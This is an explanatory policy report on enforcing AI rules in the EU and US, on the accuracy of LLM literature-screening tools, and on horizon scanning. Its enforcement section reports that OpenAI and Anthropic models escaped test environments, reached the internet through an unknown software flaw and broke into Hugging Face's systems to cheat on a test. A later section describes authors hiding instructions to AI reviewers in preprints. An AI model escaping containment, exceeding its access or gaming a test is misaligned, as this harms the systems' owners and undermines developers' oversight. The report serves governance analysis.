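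Countries had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, 12 had partly completed the process and six had named neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark still had no national supervisor in early August.

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, appears to show the opposite. It counts an average of more than 70 authorities per country and says that governments did submit their lists. Most of these authorities are probably existing regulators of products such as toys, lifts and medical devices that were given AI as an extra responsibility. A long list doesn't mean that any of them has hired someone who can examine an AI system. CMS also worries that so many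 authorities will interpret the rules differently.

The omnibus delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. A national authority that would have had no AI staff in August 2026 now has sixteen more months to hire some before the first of these rules apply.

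Until then, a rejected job applicant can't rely on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, though laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. The delay gives the AI Office no extra time for its work on general-purpose models, because the rules for those models kept their original date. Where there is extra time, it helps only if governments use it. The European Commission warns in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement depends on countries giving their authorities adequate resources.

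### The OpenAI and Anthropic cases

The office's first serious test concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Stan reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Days later, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by its own models.

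Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting that Constantin summarises. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. On 6 December the Commission said publicly that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

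At its 2025 pace of one notable model every 19 days, OpenAI would release about seven models between its July disclosure and early December. By the time an investigation finds fault with how OpenAI contained its models in July, the company may have already replaced those safeguards. The investigation could still settle what the law requires of later models.

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the models broke out during tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If they are right, the office could not fine either company for these break-ins, however many staff it had.

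The exemption made more sense when an untested model could do little harm outside the laboratory. To find out whether a model can hack, a company has to let it try, and regulators shouldn't discourage such tests. But once the model reaches someone else's computers, the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model is on sale. Legislators could keep the exemption for experiments and still require developers to contain them.

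### The United States

US federal agencies can also act against AI developers, but mostly through an executive order and older laws. President Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough for one three-week examination if the examiners are ready when the model arrives.

The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet the Commerce Department's export controls kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from 12 June to 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. On that reading, the US government had more immediate power over a released model in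 June than the AI Office did, although Congress had passed no law for this purpose.

Outsiders can't tell how well the government uses that power. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration won't disclose how the framework works. Outsiders don't know how many people examine the models or what would make a model fail, so they can't judge whether the examiners are keeping up. Developers also don't know what they have to prove.

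The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is investigating AI companies after they have released their models. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (October 2026). Because the FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, it can act without a new AI law. But that power is easier to use against a company that misled its customers than against one that was honest about a dangerous model. The FTC also has no standing duty to examine each new model, so whether it does depends on its priorities at the time.

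California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for the most advanced models. All three laws rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. California's SB 53 came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits it with inspiring the other two.

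In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Neither state already had a large staff of AI specialists to assign to the work.

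The states have to compete for those specialists with the companies they oversee. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a trend, but losing even one specialist would affect an office this new.

### Which incidents must companies report?

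The EU and the states have given companies a legal duty to tell them about some incidents. The duties differ in what they cover and how quickly a report is due:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
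| EU code of practice, for its signatories | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

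SB 53 sets a high threshold for what counts as an incident. An incident counts if death or injury results from a developer losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

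Most incidents in the public databases, such as a chatbot inventing a court case or a scammer faking a picture of a puppy, would fall far below this threshold. An emergency office doesn't need reports of them, and the high threshold keeps them from overwhelming a small staff.

It also excludes events that regulators would want to know about. The summer break-ins apparently injured nobody, so they would have to qualify under the deception rule, and a company could argue that its models were attacking other people's systems, not deceiving their developer. The break-ins seem to fit better under the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. But according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

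Beyond its incident rule, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This gives California a way to ask about unreleased models. The EU's exemption may prevent the AI Office from doing the same. A summary written by the developer is weaker evidence than a test, but it gives officials something specific to question.

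It is too early to say how many reports the new duties produce. SB 53 requires California to publish an anonymised summary each year, beginning in January 2027. The EU Act sets no date for a similar public count of reports about general-purpose models. A low number in California would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that few serious incidents happened, that companies missed them, or that company lawyers read the threshold narrowly. Ziosi and colleagues say the state still has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it.

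H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define terms that people now use loosely, including vulnerabilities, hazards, accidents, misuse and adverse events. It would also lay out a path to federal reporting that begins with voluntary reports. McGregor expects a political fight over the terms and thresholds. Shared definitions would at least let officials combine reports from several states without counting different things, but a voluntary system would still tend to miss the incidents that companies most want to hide.

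### Too few staff, too little power or too little will?

People who think enforcement is failing disagree about why. Some blame a staff shortage at the AI Office. In 2024, Voss pointed out that the British institute seemed to have more than 150 people working on advanced AI and no law to enforce, while the EU had a law and about 30 people. AI Founders argues that a team of 36 can enforce the Act only selectively, mostly in response to complaints.

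But the office has sent its requests and pursued the summer's main incidents, so a lack of staff has not stopped it from starting. The shortage should matter more later, when the office has to test models in depth, answer a large company's lawyers and follow up on 30 other developers at the same time. By contrast, the British institute has the people to run demanding tests, but a company that dislikes the results doesn't have to obey it.

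For the break-ins, the limits of the law look more important than the number of staff. More staff can't remove an exemption or start asking about an incident that no one has reported and the company hasn't published. The office has strong powers over a model on the market, and it can demand source code and interview a company's employees, which is well beyond what METR could insist on. Its powers are weaker before release, when preventing harm would be easiest.

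Political will affects both problems, because politicians set the budgets and write the exemptions. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation. They worried about economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. The newspaper also reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and that tight budgets had hampered enforcement. Voss, a political ally of von der Leyen, now says that enforcement falls short of what he would like and that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes this fast.

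The delay in naming national authorities is the clearest case of weak political will. Governments can name a regulator without hiring any AI experts, yet six still had not named one more than ten months after the deadline. Some may have been waiting for their parliaments to pass a law, but that explains a delay of a few months better than one of nearly a year.

The absence of fines is much weaker evidence. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, in 2023. It opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, as Christoph recalls. By that standard, an AI Office that has issued no fines after four months is on schedule. If it has opened no investigations by next summer, despite detailed public admissions from two companies, a lack of will would become the more likely explanation.

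The will and legal power to act don't guarantee good oversight, because a government that can remove a model in a day can also do it for a bad reason. The US Commerce Department acted against Anthropic faster than the EU could have, but without published criteria or a public record of the evidence.

### Could a small regulator be enough?

Some supporters of transparency laws think the regulator doesn't need to be large, because developers should do most of the work. The company would test the model, write down why it believes the risks are acceptable and hand over the evidence, and the regulator would check a sample. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 similarly, as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets the government verify their claims. They think this makes sense because the companies have much of the expertise.

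Large fines can deter violations even when checks are rare. Suppose Alphabet could save money by skipping a required test, and believed there was a 5% chance that the AI Office would find out and impose the maximum fine of €9 billion. The expected fine would be €450 million, probably far more than the test would cost. The threat is weaker for a young company. A developer with €1 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €30 million, which may seem worth paying to release a model months before a competitor.

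The calculation also assumes that the regulator can recognise a bad safety argument. Even METR's specialists couldn't settle all their doubts about Anthropic's August report, and officials with less experience might only check that every section of a report is present. Christoph warns that developers could then produce paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no safety information anyone can act on.

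A developer can also have a duty to hand over evidence without carrying the burden of proof. To fine a developer under the EU Act, the Commission has to find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays on the market. If developers carried the burden of proof, as they do for new medicines, a model would stay off the market until its developer had persuaded the regulator. A shortage of staff would then delay releases instead of letting unexamined models through. The US Food and Drug Administration works this way and still employs thousands of people, partly because companies and patients won't accept indefinite delays.

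A small regulator could probably check whether developers have done the tests they promised, particularly if only a few companies make the most capable models, but it could not judge the safety of every important model for itself. Pour Demain's figure of about 160 staff seems a sensible minimum for doing some of both, though nobody has worked out from experience how many investigations a staff that size could handle.

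### Would stricter rules cost too much?

Others object to adding more rules. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. A rule that requires a specific test may keep companies running it long after models score near the maximum on it. Strict rules also delay useful products, and large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller rivals. If only Europe adopts strict rules, developers may release their models there later or not at all.

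Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. Both sides could be right about different rules, and neither has good measurements. A company can count its legal bills every month, but it would take years to learn how many harms the Act prevented, so the costs tend to look more certain than the benefits, even where the benefits are larger.

The objection is stronger against detailed new requirements than against enforcing existing duties. If each official cost €150,000, a staff of 160 would cost €24 million a year, less than 0.3% of the largest fine the Commission could impose on Alphabet. Companies already have to write the documents, and paying enough officials to read them would add little to the companies' costs.

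## How reliably can AI tools sort the research literature?

Safety researchers, evaluators and regulators could cover more of the literature if software did the first sorting. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) cites earlier work in which people took about 89 seconds to screen one paper and language models screened about 110 papers a minute. At those speeds, 10,000 papers would take one person about 247 hours and a model about an hour and a half.

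Most of the evidence on whether such tools find the right papers comes from systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study on a question, apply written rules about which ones to include, and combine the results. A review takes 67 weeks on average, so reviewers have good reason to want help. A tool can take over any of five steps:

1. Searching databases for papers that might be relevant
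2. Screening the titles and abstracts
3. Reading the full text of the papers that remain
4. Extracting data, such as how many people or models a study tested
5. Summarising the findings

Later steps in a literature review don't recover relevant papers that earlier steps missed. If a search finds 80% of the relevant papers, screening keeps 95% of those, and the full-text check keeps 95% of the remainder, the reader ends up with about 72% of the relevant papers. A tool's published recall usually covers only one of these steps.

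Researchers have tested searching less than any other step. Reviewers normally use long combinations of keywords, which work badly for a new danger that has no settled name. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025, *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*) instead had a language model read a database's records directly to find randomised trials. A tool that reads every record has to download them all, and in May 2026 arXiv put off raising its limits on automated downloads because heavy use was already straining its servers (Maltzan, 2026, *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits*). Catalogues are also missing many abstracts. According to ETO's *Documentation*, 51% of the more than 280 million articles in its collection have no abstract available, though the share for recent AI papers is probably much lower.

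### Two kinds of screening tool

In active learning, a person labels a few papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a model learns from those labels to rank the remaining papers by likely relevance. The person then labels the top-ranked papers, and the model uses the new labels to rank the rest again. ASReview is a well-known tool of this kind.

Active-learning software changes the order in which a person screens papers but doesn't reject any. The person decides when to stop, often after a long run of irrelevant papers, and leaves the rest unread. A relevant paper that looks unlike the other relevant ones is likely to be near the end of the list, so the person could easily stop before reaching it.

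The other design needs no labelled examples. The reviewer writes down what to include and exclude, and a language model applies those criteria to each title and abstract. For a review of deception by AI models, the reviewer might include any paper that reports tests of a language model for deceptive behaviour, and exclude papers about people who use AI to deceive others.

Small changes to the instructions can make a large difference to how well a model sorts papers. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) compared three prompts on 22 models, using a score that gives recall more weight than precision. Asking whether a paper met the inclusion criteria raised the score by 17% over a generic question. Also asking for reasons to exclude the paper raised the score by 29%.

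Active learning suits someone who can recognise a relevant paper but would struggle to define what makes it relevant. Written criteria are better when nobody has labelled any papers yet, or when the same search has to run every day.

### A worked example

Suppose a search returns 10,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant, and a tool has 95% recall and 90% specificity. The tool flags 190 of the relevant papers and 10% of the 9,800 irrelevant ones, which is 980. People then screen 1,170 papers instead of 10,000 and miss 10 relevant ones. At 89 seconds per paper, screening takes 29 hours instead of 247.

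A more cautious setting, with 99% recall and 70% specificity, would miss only two relevant papers, but people would have to screen 3,138. Finding the eight extra papers would take them about 49 more hours, or about six hours per paper.

The effect of missing ten papers depends on which ten they are. If the tool missed papers at random, a danger described in five of the 200 papers would almost certainly still be found, because the chance of missing all five is about one in three million.

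But AI tools probably miss some kinds of paper more than others. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) note in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* that a model may rely too heavily on prominent topic words or apply a criterion too strictly. Both errors are more likely when a paper uses new terms for a new problem.

Suppose the ten missed papers are the only ones about a newly discovered way for models to evade monitoring. Overall recall is still 95%, but recall on the new subject is zero. A researcher who relied on the tool would conclude that nobody had studied the problem.

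A medical reviewer can often tolerate a tool that misses studies at random, because an average over 190 trials will be close to the average over 200. Random misses are a bigger problem for safety researchers, who are often looking for an exception, such as the one experiment in which a safeguard failed.

### Results from medicine

The best results come from medicine. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) presents otto-SR, a system that uses language models for the whole review process, from search to analysis. In screening, otto-SR had 96.7% recall and 97.9% specificity, while the usual arrangement of two human screeners had 81.7% recall and 98.1% specificity.

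The comparison covered 32,357 records from five reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* also describes a rerun of 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The otto-SR system found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. After people checked its work, the new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance from a third. Its developers ran these tests themselves, so an independent repeat would be more convincing. But the extra studies are hard to dismiss, because two people reviewed every discrepancy.

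Six models also did well in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. On 800 records from Cochrane reviews, the best recall was 100% for the models and 77.5% for the human researchers. The best precision was 93%, but it would be much lower in a real search because the test set was balanced between relevant and irrelevant records.

Other studies show that results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, three models screened the records for five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, but Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. Each review had 20 to 70 eligible studies, so missing one could lower the share found by as much as five percentage points.

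*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on four reviews with open models. Recall averaged 83.6% and specificity only 36.6%. A reviewer who picked one of those prompts without testing it could easily get a tool that missed a sixth of the relevant papers and still flagged most of the irrelevant ones.

Training a model for one particular review is another option. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a very small model trained this way reached 91.2% recall and 86.4% specificity on 8,277 records. Some of those records may have been in the training data, which would inflate these figures. People must also label thousands of papers before training, so this approach makes most sense for an organization that expects to ask the same question for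 years.

### Harder subjects

Outside medicine, the results are much less encouraging. Huotala and colleagues tested 15 models on software-engineering papers from 24 reviews. On a sample of 5% of the papers, seven older models missed an average of 49% of the relevant ones, while eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, missed 59%.

The newer models were more selective. About 64% of the papers they flagged were relevant, compared with 58% for the older models. They also scored slightly better, on average across the reviews, on a measure that accounts for both flagging irrelevant papers and missing relevant ones. Greater selectivity may suit someone who wants a short reading list, but it is worse for an oversight body, which most needs to avoid missing relevant papers.

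The subject of the review made more difference than the choice of model. On the full set of 34,528 papers, the models missed 18% of the relevant papers in the easiest review and 85% in the hardest. The instructions were partly at fault, because some criteria, such as the year or place of publication, can't be checked from a title and abstract. But when the researchers rewrote the criteria for seven of the reviews, the models found only slightly more of the relevant papers.

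Medicine probably has an advantage because its questions are more uniform. A criterion such as "randomised trials of this drug in adults with this disease" leaves little to interpret, and medical abstracts usually state the study design.

The table applies the rates from several of these studies to the earlier example of 10,000 papers, 200 of them relevant. The specificity in the last row is estimated from the precision that Huotala and colleagues report.

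| Who or what did the screening | Recall | Specificity | Relevant papers missed | Papers left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR, five medical reviews | 96.7% | 97.9% | 7 | 399 |
| Two people, same reviews | 81.7% | 98.1% | 37 | 350 |
| Small model trained for one review | 91.2% | 86.4% | 18 | 1,517 |
| Average of 515 prompts, four medical reviews | 83.6% | 36.6% | 33 | 6,380 |
| Eight newer models, 24 software-engineering reviews | 41% | about 94% | 118 | about 670 |

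A model may miss far fewer relevant papers if it is told to keep doubtful ones. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of language models that judge whether software has passed a test, used Claude Opus 4.8 with that instruction to screen 2,245 records. Two people then screened 385 of the records without seeing the model's labels. The model had kept all but one of the roughly 110 records they judged relevant, a recall of 99.1%.

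That figure is probably too high for the whole search. The 385 records included everything the model had kept but only a sample of what it had discarded. If the sample was typical, the one miss in it implies about eight in the full set and a recall of about 93%. One miss is very little to estimate from, but even 93% is far above what Huotala and colleagues found.

### Human screeners also miss papers

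Defenders of these tools point out that people also miss relevant papers. The two-person teams in the otto-SR comparison missed 18% of them, and the best human result in the 800-record test was a miss rate of 22.5%. Rejecting a tool for missing 5% makes sense only if there is a better alternative, and one person screening alone is not better.

Figalová and colleagues compared human and AI screeners on a difficult subject, the social meaning of eye gaze. A lead reviewer, a team of four trained assistants and several language models screened the same 1,131 records. The lead reviewer, the team and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found 82% to 83% of the 316 eligible papers. These figures may all be too high, because nobody checked the full text of papers that no screener had put forward.

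The two GPT-5.4 runs used the same instructions and records but disagreed on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Keeping every paper that either run kept would have raised recall to about 87%, with some extra reading. Because the results depend partly on chance, an oversight body that relies on a single run may miss eligible papers that an inexpensive second run could catch.

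Adding a second model may help less than people expect. Huotala and colleagues found that different models usually made the same decisions, including many of the wrong ones. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) warns that models can agree closely with each other but much less with people, though its own screening relied partly on agreement between two models.

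The best reason to hold a widely used tool to a higher standard than a person is that all its users can make the same mistakes. If twenty research groups each have someone who misses 18% of the relevant papers, the groups will miss partly different ones, and somebody will probably notice an important result. But they may all miss the same 5% if they use the same tool with the same criteria.

Pairing a person with a tool would reduce this risk. If their errors were unrelated, a person who misses 18% of relevant papers and a tool that misses 5% would together miss less than 1%. In practice, vague abstracts are hard for both, so they would probably miss some of the same papers. The person would also have to screen all 10,000 papers, so the tool would save no screening work.

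### Do the results carry over to AI safety?

AI tools have rarely been tested directly on AI safety papers. The clearest test comes from ETO, which checked its safety classifier against part of the 2,806 titles and abstracts that its staff had labelled by hand. The classifier had 79.8% recall and 73.1% precision.

Those rates are good enough for counting papers, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. At 73.1% precision, about 15,000 of them aren't about safety, while at 79.8% recall the classifier missed about 10,000 that are. Correcting for both errors would give a total of about 51,000. The classifier's results would make a poor reading list, with more than a quarter of the entries irrelevant and a fifth of the relevant papers missing. The list could be even worse in practice, since ETO's staff chose many of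 the test articles because they looked related to safety, and safety papers are much rarer in AI research as a whole.

ETO's classifier relies on keywords and older statistical methods, and a current language model would probably do better. But disagreement between human labellers limits how much improvement anyone could demonstrate. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, they agreed with ETO's staff on only 75%. A tool that matched the staff's labels perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on a quarter of those articles if it were tested against the other researchers' labels.

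Inconsistent vocabulary is part of the problem. Figalová and colleagues describe fields that use one label for different things and several labels for the same thing, and AI safety does both. Silva points out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" can be social or statistical.

Definitions cause even larger differences. Silva compared the labels with those from a study of overlapping conferences by Roytburg and Miller, who count robustness and explainability as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva's method gave only 27% the same label. Both studies used language models, and this gap could arise even if both models applied their definitions correctly.

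In Silva's check on the labels, a person reviewed only the papers on which the two models disagreed, so the check could miss mistakes that both models made, such as dropping the same important paper.

Counts are least certain for the rarest topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a model and categories similar to Silva's on three large conferences and found 55 papers that test for dangerous capabilities. Silva found only 11, in a collection that covers those three conferences and seven others. The first count includes 2019 and 2026, which Silva's doesn't, but those two years would have to supply at least 44 of the 55 papers to explain the whole difference. A policymaker who asked how much work exists on dangerous capabilities could get very different answers from two careful projects.

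Huotala and colleagues provide a rough test on a related subject. One of the 24 reviews in their study, by Tambon and colleagues, is about certifying safety-critical systems that use machine learning. On the full set of papers for that review, nine models missed an average of 54% of the relevant papers, slightly worse than the 49% average for all the reviews.

Preprints make it harder to keep a complete list of papers because authors revise and sometimes rename them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* couldn't retrieve the full text of 45 papers from one conference because their titles had changed. A tool that searches only arXiv also misses safety research in blog posts and company reports, however well it screens what it finds.

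The free newsletter *The Guardrail* already uses a language model to pick out and label safety research among each day's new arXiv papers, and it ranks ten papers a week by significance and novelty. Its developer says that the model "catches most things" but gives no measurement of the share of safety papers it finds. That is acceptable here, because a reader who misses a paper is no worse off than without the newsletter. An institute would need to know that share before letting its staff stop looking elsewhere.

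Narrow questions are the most promising way to use these tools in AI safety. Even experts can disagree about whether a paper is relevant to AI safety, but two people could usually agree on whether it tests for changes in a language model's behaviour when the model recognises that it is being tested. A safety institute could run fifty such narrow questions a day. In a student project on papers from NeurIPS, Wielinga found that a language model could reliably tell whether a paper was empirical, theoretical or both, partly because proofs and benchmarks are easy to spot. Narrow questions won't reveal a danger that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to think of each question.

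### Errors after screening

After finding a paper, a reader still has to learn what it contains. In medicine, the otto-SR system extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for human researchers, across 4,495 data points from 495 studies.

Zabaleta and Lin found a much wider range when they tested 22 openly available models on 888 papers about automating literature reviews, a branch of AI research. The models gave the right publication year 97% of the time, but their labels for a paper's computational method overlapped only 37% with the researchers' labels. The strongest models recovered 30% of the evaluation results that people had recorded and 25% of the limitations.

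Safety researchers often most need to know a paper's limitations. If a paper reports that a new monitor caught every attempt at sabotage, the reader has to know whether the test covered one small model or ten large ones, and whether the models had information about the monitor. A tool that captures the result but misses three quarters of the limitations makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

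AI summaries can overgeneralize research findings. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models gave broader conclusions than the research supported. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

An overgeneralised summary can be hard to spot because its wording may be nearly right. For example, "The training reduced deception in two small models" might become "the training reduces deception". A regulator who read the second version could wrongly assume that the method works on models now on the market.

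The newer models in that study tended to generalise more than the older ones. All ten are now well behind the best available, so their exact rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the finding is a reason not to assume that each new model will fix the problem. Anyone who plans to rely on summaries should compare a sample of their own tool's summaries with the original papers.

Chatbots may also cite invented references in their summaries. Tools that retrieve papers from a database and link each claim to one of them largely avoid this problem, but readers still have to check the paper before relying on the claim.

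### Hidden instructions and AI reviewers

A language model receives a paper and the user's instructions as one stream of text, so an author can try to instruct the model by putting instructions in the paper. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv preprints with messages to AI reviewers, such as a request to give only positive reviews. The authors had written the messages in white or tiny type that a person would not notice.

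A company could use the same trick to mislead a tool that sorts safety research, by hiding a request in its paper to rank it highly or to leave out the section on failures. Software can remove invisible text before the model reads the paper, but not visible sentences written mainly to influence the model. Developers of sorting tools should test them with planted instructions, much as banks test their staff with fake phishing emails.

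Conferences have begun to try AI in peer review. AAAI, a large AI conference, added an AI-written review to the human ones for its 2026 meeting. The AI review carried no score, and people made the decisions. In a 2025 trial at ICLR, a language model sent some reviewers private comments on their draft reviews. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews.

Helping human reviewers is the safer use of AI, because a reviewer can ignore a bad comment. But a review revised after AI feedback isn't necessarily more accurate. To find out whether AI reviewers catch serious flaws, organisers could plant known errors in a set of papers and count how many human and AI reviewers each find. Until someone has done that at scale, an AI review is weak evidence that a paper's results are sound.

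### Checking what the tool discarded

People can also trust a tool too much. They notice its false alarms because they see the papers it flags, but they never see the relevant papers it discards. A tool that misses many relevant papers can therefore seem better than one that misses almost none, if it raises fewer false alarms.

Some tools give each paper a probability of being relevant. These scores are helpful only if they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the papers scored at 90% are relevant. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) found that single models' scores were often poorly calibrated on two reviews. Having a second model criticise the first one's decision made the scores much more accurate but only modestly improved recall, the share of relevant papers found.

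Checking a tool by reading a small sample of the papers it discarded can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the tool in the worked example had a recall of 70% and so missed 60 of the 200 relevant papers. Those 60 would be scattered among 8,880 discarded ones. Someone who read 100 of the discarded papers would have about an even chance of finding no relevant paper. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 440, which would take eleven hours.

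Zabaleta and Lin did this kind of check after choosing a combination of models that found every relevant paper in a test set. The models then discarded 36,816 of the remaining records, saving about 90% of the reading. Zabaleta and Lin read 500 of the discarded records and found two that were relevant. At that rate, the discarded records would contain about 147 relevant papers, on top of the 1,767 that the models had found. Recall would be about 92%, though with only two misses in the sample, it could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

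Medical reviewers have started to set rules for using AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a joint position adopted by Cochrane and three partner organisations. Reviewers remain responsible for their reviews, including for the decision to use AI. They must report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, and developers should publish enough about their tools for others to decide whether to use them. According to Cochrane, reviewers must also ensure that AI doesn't compromise the rigour of the review.

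An AI safety institute could adopt the same rules now. It should add a requirement to publish how many discarded papers its staff checked and how many of those were relevant, because outsiders need both numbers to estimate what the tool missed.

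## Do horizon-scanning units see developments early enough?

A screening tool can find papers only on dangers that somebody has thought to ask about. Researchers and governments use horizon scanning to decide what to ask about next. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, Sutherland, Clout and colleagues describe it as identifying emerging issues early enough for researchers to study them. Hines, Yu and colleagues, some of whom worked at the European Medicines Agency, write that organisations around the world are adopting it to cope with rapid innovation.

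### How a scan works

A typical scan has five steps:

1. A group of people collect early signs of change from papers, company announcements, conference talks and conversations with colleagues.
2. The organisers remove duplicates, old news and anything too vague to investigate.
3. Experts score the remaining issues, usually on how new they are, how likely they are to develop and how much they would matter.
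4. The group publishes the highest-scoring issues with a short explanation of each.
5. Some years later, somebody checks what became of them.

Experts often score developments using the Delphi method, in which they score anonymously, see everyone's scores and reasons, and then score again. Suppose seven experts rate how serious it would be if AI agents began hiring people online to run errands for them. Six give it between 20 and 40 out of 100, and one gives it 90 because she has seen an early case. After reading her reason, the others may raise their scores to 60. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one.

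The second round can also do harm. If the six don't find her reason convincing, she may lower her score to fit in, and the issue drops off the list. An unusual opinion is often what a scan is meant to find, so the organisers should keep the first-round scores and look again at any issue that one person rated very highly.

Doos (2016) reviewed forecasting methods in healthcare and found that asking experts was the most common approach and building detailed scenarios was among the least used. According to the Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019), conservation scanners' most successful issues have been specific ones, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague issues are hard to respond to, and most people have already heard of them. In an AI scan, "models may behave better when they recognise a test" would be a useful issue to put to experts, unlike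 "criminals may misuse AI".

People often use "horizon scanning" loosely to include forecasting and evidence synthesis. Forecasters give dates and probabilities, such as a 60% chance that an AI agent will steal more than $10 million by the end of 2027, so their forecasts can be scored. Evidence synthesis summarises what existing studies have found, and it can be accurate in every detail but still come too late. A scan that only lists possibilities can hardly be wrong, but it can leave out the one that mattered.

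### Who does this for AI?

Most bodies that watch AI for governments do evidence synthesis or testing, with a little forecasting. The best-known synthesis is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the AI safety summit at Bletchley in Britain. Its first edition came out in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. Trowers, a law firm, notes that this edition also contains scenarios and forecasts, based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

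A report on this scale takes a long time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists advisers who worked on its planning from February to July 2025, so planning began about a year before publication.

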